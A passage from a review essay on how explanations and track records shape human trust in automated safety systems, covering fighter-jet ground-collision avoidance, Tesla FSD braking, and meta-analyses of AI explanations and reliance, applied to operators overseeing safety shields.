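Lyons and colleagues worried from the start that pilots would trust the system too much. The designers assumed that pilots would fly exactly as before. But a pilot who believes the system will always intervene might fly more aggressively, and the chevrons make this easier by showing how close the aircraft is to the limit. Ho and colleagues later found that the chevrons might change how pilots fly during operations.

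By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons on actual operations and when training for strafing, in which a jet dives at a target on the ground and fires its gun. Lyons lists this among the signs of acceptance. The chevrons may have made strafing safer by showing pilots when to pull out, but they may also have let pilots dive lower than before, which would use up some of the safety margin the system had added. The published summary doesn't establish either effect, and higher trust is consistent with both. Finding out would require flight recorder data, rather than interviews, to compare how low pilots flew before and after they had the system.

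### Drivers and unexpected braking

Tesla drivers supervise software that drives continuously, so they see its mistakes far more often than a pilot sees an automatic recovery. Their job is also closer to supervising an AI agent, except that here the person corrects the machine. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of "Full Self-Driving Beta", which requires the driver to watch the road constantly.

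The researchers searched the transcripts for passages in which a word for a driving task, such as "brake", appeared near a word for safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and whether the driver's reaction was positive. The table combines their counts for accelerating, changing lanes and keeping in lane, and shows braking separately. The counts are numbers of passages, and one person may have contributed several.

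| Driver's reaction | Braking as wanted | Braking not as wanted | Other tasks as wanted | Other tasks not as wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 19 | 7 | 22 | 6 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 21 | 0 | 16 |
| Trusted the system | 8 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Half of the 125 passages are about braking. Drivers usually reacted negatively when the car braked in a way they didn't want, but in 9 of 35 passages they still felt safe or trusted the system. Some of these drivers relied on being able to take over. One nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator because "if it brakes suddenly, I can quickly override it". This habit would protect the driver against needless braking, but it could also lead them to override the car when there is a real obstacle, before they have had time to look.

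Other drivers changed their minds as they gained experience. One noticed that the car often moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be. Another distrusted the automatic lane changes at first, but gained confidence by confirming each change the car proposed. This driver saw both what the car intended to do and a growing record of good choices, and it is impossible to say which mattered more.

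The counts are rough. The search missed anyone who expressed trust in other words, and "comfort" counted as a sign of both safety and trust. The link between unwanted behaviour and bad feelings is also partly circular, because drivers who call a manoeuvre unsafe will rarely say they wanted it. More importantly, the study relied on drivers' accounts of what happened. One participant lacked trust because the car would slam on the brakes when it detected a pedestrian on a crosswalk. That could have been a false alarm or a correct decision that the driver hadn't expected. Suryana and colleagues recommend adding data from the cars. They also recruited through social media among people who had joined a test programme, so the sample probably included few people who had given up on the software.

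There is less evidence on ordinary automatic emergency braking, and it covers attitudes more than use. The review *Understanding Elderly Drivers' Perception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found that older drivers had relatively high trust in systems that brake for them but worried about false alerts and malfunctions. Those who had used driver assistance before tended to trust new systems more. In *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd, 2020), volunteers drove five vehicles with automated steering and speed control, and their opinion of the automation depended on the vehicle. General attitudes to automation can't explain all of that difference, since the same people tried different cars. But attitudes don't show how many owners leave automatic braking on or switch it off after a false alarm.

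People may also keep a system on without trusting it in every situation. *Understanding Is Key* surveyed railway signallers whose software sets routes for trains automatically. Their overall trust was neutral. They all agreed that the software performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. They didn't disable it altogether. The study suggests that signallers may learn when to trust the software and take over the rest of the time. This is close to appropriate reliance, but it leaves them with the least help during disruption, when their workload is highest.

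### Explanation or track record

Field studies involve real danger, years of use and people who can switch the system off, all of which laboratory studies lack, but they are poor at identifying causes. Between the first and third years, F-16 pilots heard about more saves, experienced more activations, received better training and learned more about the design. The system also changed, because the researchers worked with the engineers to improve it. Over the same period, the number of survey responses fell by almost half. If sceptical pilots were less likely to take part in later years, the reported rise in trust is too large.

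The chevrons alone can't explain the high trust in the third year, because pilots already had them and liked them in the first year, when trust was moderate at best. They may, however, have become more useful as pilots learned to read them. Having been rescued can't explain the high trust either. If the activation figures mean what they appear to, about two thirds of pilots in the third year had never been rescued, yet trust was close to universal. Most pilots must have relied on training, demonstrations and other people's accounts.

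Lyons names performance as the key driver in the second year and gives saves the most prominent place in the third. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) is consistent with this. It analysed a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, probably the one from the first year, and found a strong relationship between how useful pilots considered the system and whether they used it, though using it may also have led pilots to find it useful. Drivers without any experience of automation seem to base their trust in it on their trust in the manufacturers and regulators. *Trust Experience and Behavioural Adaptation to In Vehicle Technology* found that the two were associated, much as the reputation of the testers had helped Auto-GCAS gain pilots' trust.

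The track record probably contributed more to pilots' trust than explanation did, but the two are hard to separate even in principle, because a video of a save shows both that the system works and how it works. Explanation seems to have mattered most when something went wrong. Pilots who knew the cause of an early error could tell whether to expect it again, and a nuisance they understood didn't stop them from trusting the system. The Air Force could have learned more by giving some squadrons the technical briefing first and others the video, then comparing their trust and how often they switched the system off.

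It may be harder to build up such a record for a shield. Auto-GCAS acts so late that anyone who watches the recording can see the crash coming. The shield for the water tank keeps the valve closed at 95 litres, when nothing looks wrong, and a recording would not show the overflow it prevented. The earlier a shield intervenes, the fewer of its successes an operator can recognise without an explanation.

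## What general research finds about explanations and reliance

Most research on AI explanations does not involve shields. In a typical experiment, a person judges whether a hotel review is fake or a product is defective, and sees a model's answer, sometimes with an explanation. The person then accepts or rejects the advice, much as an operator might uphold or override a shield's block. Because the models make mistakes, these experiments include wrong advice, which the studies of shields have left out. There are also enough of these experiments to pool their results.

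### Trust as an attitude

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.20 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.22) between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results section. It means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

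The results also vary widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The published variance between studies is 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095, so the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. The selection criteria mention composite reliability, a statistic for questionnaires, so participants in many studies probably rated explainability as well as trust. Someone who likes a system may rate both highly, so the correlation can't show how much trust would rise if designers added an explanation.

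Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. Their analysis covers both. An interface that explained only a shield's successful blocks would be trust enforcement, even if every explanation were faithful.

Higher trust does not necessarily make reliance more appropriate. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment with dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to switch from a wrong judgement to correct advice, but less likely to keep a right judgement when the advice was wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these two tendencies, but its test statistics give about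 6% and 4%. The printed figures are probably unsquared correlations.

### Correct decisions

Other meta-analyses measure performance instead of attitudes. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments on explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. Participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, and different groups received different kinds of help. Haag reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

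People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who received no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone (g = 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who received advice with explanations would outscore a random person who received no help about 64% of the time, and a random person who received the advice alone about 53% of the time.

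Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the input would change the answer, had an effect of −0.02, but the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so a modest benefit remains possible. An operator learns something similar from a decision tree that lets a car keep its speed at distances above 5 metres.

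In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied a stricter standard to 74 studies, comparing people assisted by AI with the better of the person or the AI working alone. On average the combination did worse (g = −0.23), and explanations did not change that. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they asked the same question about generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. In the table, I² is the share of variation that reflects real differences between studies.

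| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Data | g | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 people | 0.52 | 86% |
| Haag | AI advice with explanations, against advice alone | 7,706 people | 0.09 | 50% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | Person with AI, against person alone | 1,955 effect sizes | 0.53 | 92.9% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | Person with AI, against the better of the two | 171 effect sizes | −0.35 | 93.8% |

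*AutoAnalysis* also reports that people gained more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002), but it measures the gain against working without AI. The studies with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks or models, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. Haag compares explained advice with advice alone, which is closer to what a shield's designer needs to know.

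The stricter standard matters for shields too, because an operator's power to override does harm if the operator and shield together make worse decisions than the shield alone. This happened in the invented example of 100 blocks, where the operator who read explanations did slightly worse than someone who upheld every block.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

An average effect near zero can result from two larger effects that cancel out. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), presented at the CHI conference in 2021, showed this with 1,626 participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The study used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave written reasons for an answer.

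People and AI working together did better than either did alone, but explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice regardless of its correctness, so they often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

Earlier studies had reported more encouraging results. Bansal and colleagues list eight, and in each of them the AI would have done better without the person. To see why that matters, suppose a person has to choose between two answers:

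change in accuracy = q × a − (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of advice that is right, a is the increase in how often people accept right advice, and b is the increase in how often they accept wrong advice. In one of the earlier studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time and the AI 87.0% of the time. If an explanation raised acceptance of all advice by 10 percentage points, accuracy would rise by 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points, even though people would be no better at noticing mistakes. If the AI were right only half the time, the same increase in acceptance wouldn't change accuracy. Most of a good shield's blocks are right, so almost any persuasive text would improve an operator's decisions on average.

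In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found less over-reliance when the explanation also highlighted evidence for the other answer, presumably because this made people consider that answer. Their main study tested an adaptive version that showed evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. The execution trees of Rieder and colleagues show only the paths that lead to harm. Adding the most likely harmless path would be a comparable change and easy to test.

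*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its experiments. Explanations written by a language model appeared to increase reliance without improving accuracy. People who saw only the AI's prediction already relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Fewer of those who read persuasive explanations outperformed the AI.

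*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) followed the same people through three stages. They got 37.0% of the answers right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation didn't improve their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they were probably rejecting a lot of correct advice. Explanations evidently don't always correct under-reliance either.

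*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable results for explanations. They raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants received a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they received separate advice for each type of data. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain must therefore have come from accepting more of the right advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

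### When checking pays

Explanations have a better record on some tasks. In an experiment from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts looked for defects. Explainable AI raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on defective and sound items) by 6.3 percentage points and the share of defects they found by 11.5 points. Both effects remained significant under every exclusion rule the researchers tried, although the gain in balanced accuracy varied from 4.8 to 7.2 points. An inspector can also confirm a claimed defect by looking at it.

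How well people perform without an explanation also matters. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies, one on detecting deceptive text and one on judging sentiment. In the deceptive text study, people did not do very well without explanations, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, so that designers can choose explanations that add what people lack. Before writing any explanations, shield designers could ask operators to predict when the shield will block an action.

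The effort of checking an AI's answer may explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues for the claim in its title. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review, describes research that uses a cost-benefit framework to identify when explanations reduce overreliance. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough.

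Suppose that 10% of an AI's answers are wrong, that correcting a missed error later takes 60 seconds, and that a check always finds the error. Checking an answer then saves 6 seconds on average. If a check takes 20 seconds, accepting every answer unchecked makes sense. An explanation that cuts the check to 4 seconds makes checking worthwhile. But if it also persuades the person that only 5% of answers are wrong, they will expect a check to save only 3 seconds and will not check. An explanation can therefore make checking faster and still increase over-reliance.

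Some people can't check an agent's work because they lack the knowledge. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who trusted AI agents when working with unfamiliar tools. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they weren't qualified to judge it. Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when the results agreed. This check is easy, but it reveals little if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

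People can also learn when an AI is likely to be wrong if they find out the right answer afterwards. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given participants this feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people received both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes.

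Operators will seldom learn whether a shield was right to block an action, because a correct block prevents the event that would prove it correct. Trainers could simulate what would have happened after each block, but a simulation based on the shield's own world model would repeat that model's mistakes. Recordings of real near misses and misread camera images would better teach operators when the shield is wrong.

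### A person who may take over

Giving advice about a single answer is simpler than acting over many steps. In *"Trust me on this"*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) model a person who watches an agent and can temporarily take over. They extend the Markov decision process with four quantities:

- the agent's policy, meaning how it chooses its actions
- the person's policy
- the cost c of each takeover
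- the number of steps h for which the person stays in control

The best moments to take over are those that increase the total reward by more than the cost. In simplified form, the person should take over in state s if

V(person for h steps, then agent) − c > V(agent continues)

where V is the expected total reward from s onwards. Suppose c is 2. If the agent is about to get stuck behind a truck, letting it continue might be worth 5 and a takeover 9, so taking over gains 2 after the cost. If the agent merely changes lanes for no reason on an open road, the values might be 9.5 and 10, and the person should leave it alone.

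The person usually doesn't know the agent's policy, so they can't estimate the right-hand side. To help them estimate it, the explanation shows them a short selection of the agent's past runs before they start supervising. The aim is to maximise the reward that the person and the agent achieve together, which may require more takeovers in some situations and fewer in others. A selection that increased trust everywhere would fail if it hid the situations where the agent needs help.

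Since nobody can measure this reward directly when choosing the runs, Menkes and colleagues propose three substitute scores. Two use groups of neural networks that estimate the value of the agent's actions. One favours summaries from which these networks reach similar estimates, particularly in situations that are normally hard to assess. The other favours summaries that lead to the same estimates as the full data. The third score trains a simple model to imitate the agent from the summary alone, and then tests it on other runs:

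score = average of log P(agent's actual action)

If the imitation gives the agent's action a probability of 0.8 in one state and 0.2 in another, the score is −0.92. If it gives 0.5 in both, the score is −0.69, which is better. The score penalises summaries that leave a viewer confidently wrong about some situations. However, it counts every state equally, including states where a mistake has no consequences. The paper criticises an earlier method for the same flaw, using the example of a car changing lanes on an open road.

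The researchers tested this third score with 160 people. The agent drove well in three lanes of a simulated highway but badly in the leftmost one. Participants watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary of five runs, then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Those who had seen the high-scoring summary chose better (p = 0.02), which shows that the choice of runs matters. The study had no group without a summary and no real takeovers, so it does not show that such explanations improve supervision.

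In a pilot study, people who saw a collision in the summary tended to associate the agent with collisions and overlook its speed and lane changes. Something similar may have happened in the xSRL study, where people who saw only one agent's riskiest moments often failed to recognise that it was the safer one.

One could adapt the model to shields by treating an override as a takeover and counting the risk of the blocked action against the override. The most useful summary would then show situations where the shield tends to be wrong, rather than its most impressive blocks.

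### What an operator can check

If explanations help mainly when people can check them, the usefulness of a shield's explanation should depend on the kind of mistake the shield has made. This is an inference from research on advice, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on shields.

| Possible mistake | What the explanation could show | How easily an operator could check it |
|---|---|---|
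| The camera misread the scene | "Object 4 metres ahead" | Easily, if they can see the road |
| The model includes an event that never happens | A path where the car ahead stops for no reason | Often, if they know the traffic |
| The model contains a wrong probability | "5% chance of slipping" | Hardly at all |
| The model leaves out a danger | Nothing, since the shield does not intervene | Not from explanations of blocks |

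A short path to a collision is a good explanation by this standard because an operator can compare each step with what they see and know. The probabilities are much harder to check. To tell a 5% chance of slipping from a 10% chance with reasonable confidence, an operator would have to count slips over roughly 150 to 200 steps. A display that gives the risk to two decimal places might look more rigorous than a simple path but would be harder to question.

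For actions that can wait, an operator could also judge the action before seeing the shield's verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares AI advice with a method that combines independent judgements from people and AI. The independent method was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain advice, while the independent method raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The independent method did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance.

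This approach might suit a guardrail that checks whether an email may leave the company, since an employee often has information about the recipient that the guardrail lacks. It would probably not suit a shield that computes risks 20 steps ahead, because the operator's unaided judgement would add little.

### Whether a proved shield needs checking

One possible objection is that all this research concerns fallible advice, whereas a formally verified shield comes with a proof. If the model, the safety rule and the sensor readings are all correct, every block is right and overriding it can only make things worse. Explanations that increased acceptance whether or not the block was correct would then do no harm, although removing the override would be simpler.

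The objection is valid but limited, because the proof covers only the model. That is why the shielded car on the simulated highway could still crash. An operator has no reason to repeat the computer's check of the shield's arithmetic, but may have good reason to check whether the road is icier than in the model or whether the camera has registered a shadow as an obstacle.

A harder problem is that a better shield gives operators less reason to check it. In the earlier example, a 4-second check was worthwhile when 10% of blocks were wrong. At 1%, the same check saves only 0.6 seconds on average, so a sensible operator would accept every block and miss the few that are wrong. Asking operators to be more vigilant is unlikely to change this. A designer could instead have the system request a check only when conditions depart from the model's assumptions, such as when the measured wind exceeds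 the strongest wind in the model. Operators would then check less often, but they would do so when the proof offers the least protection.
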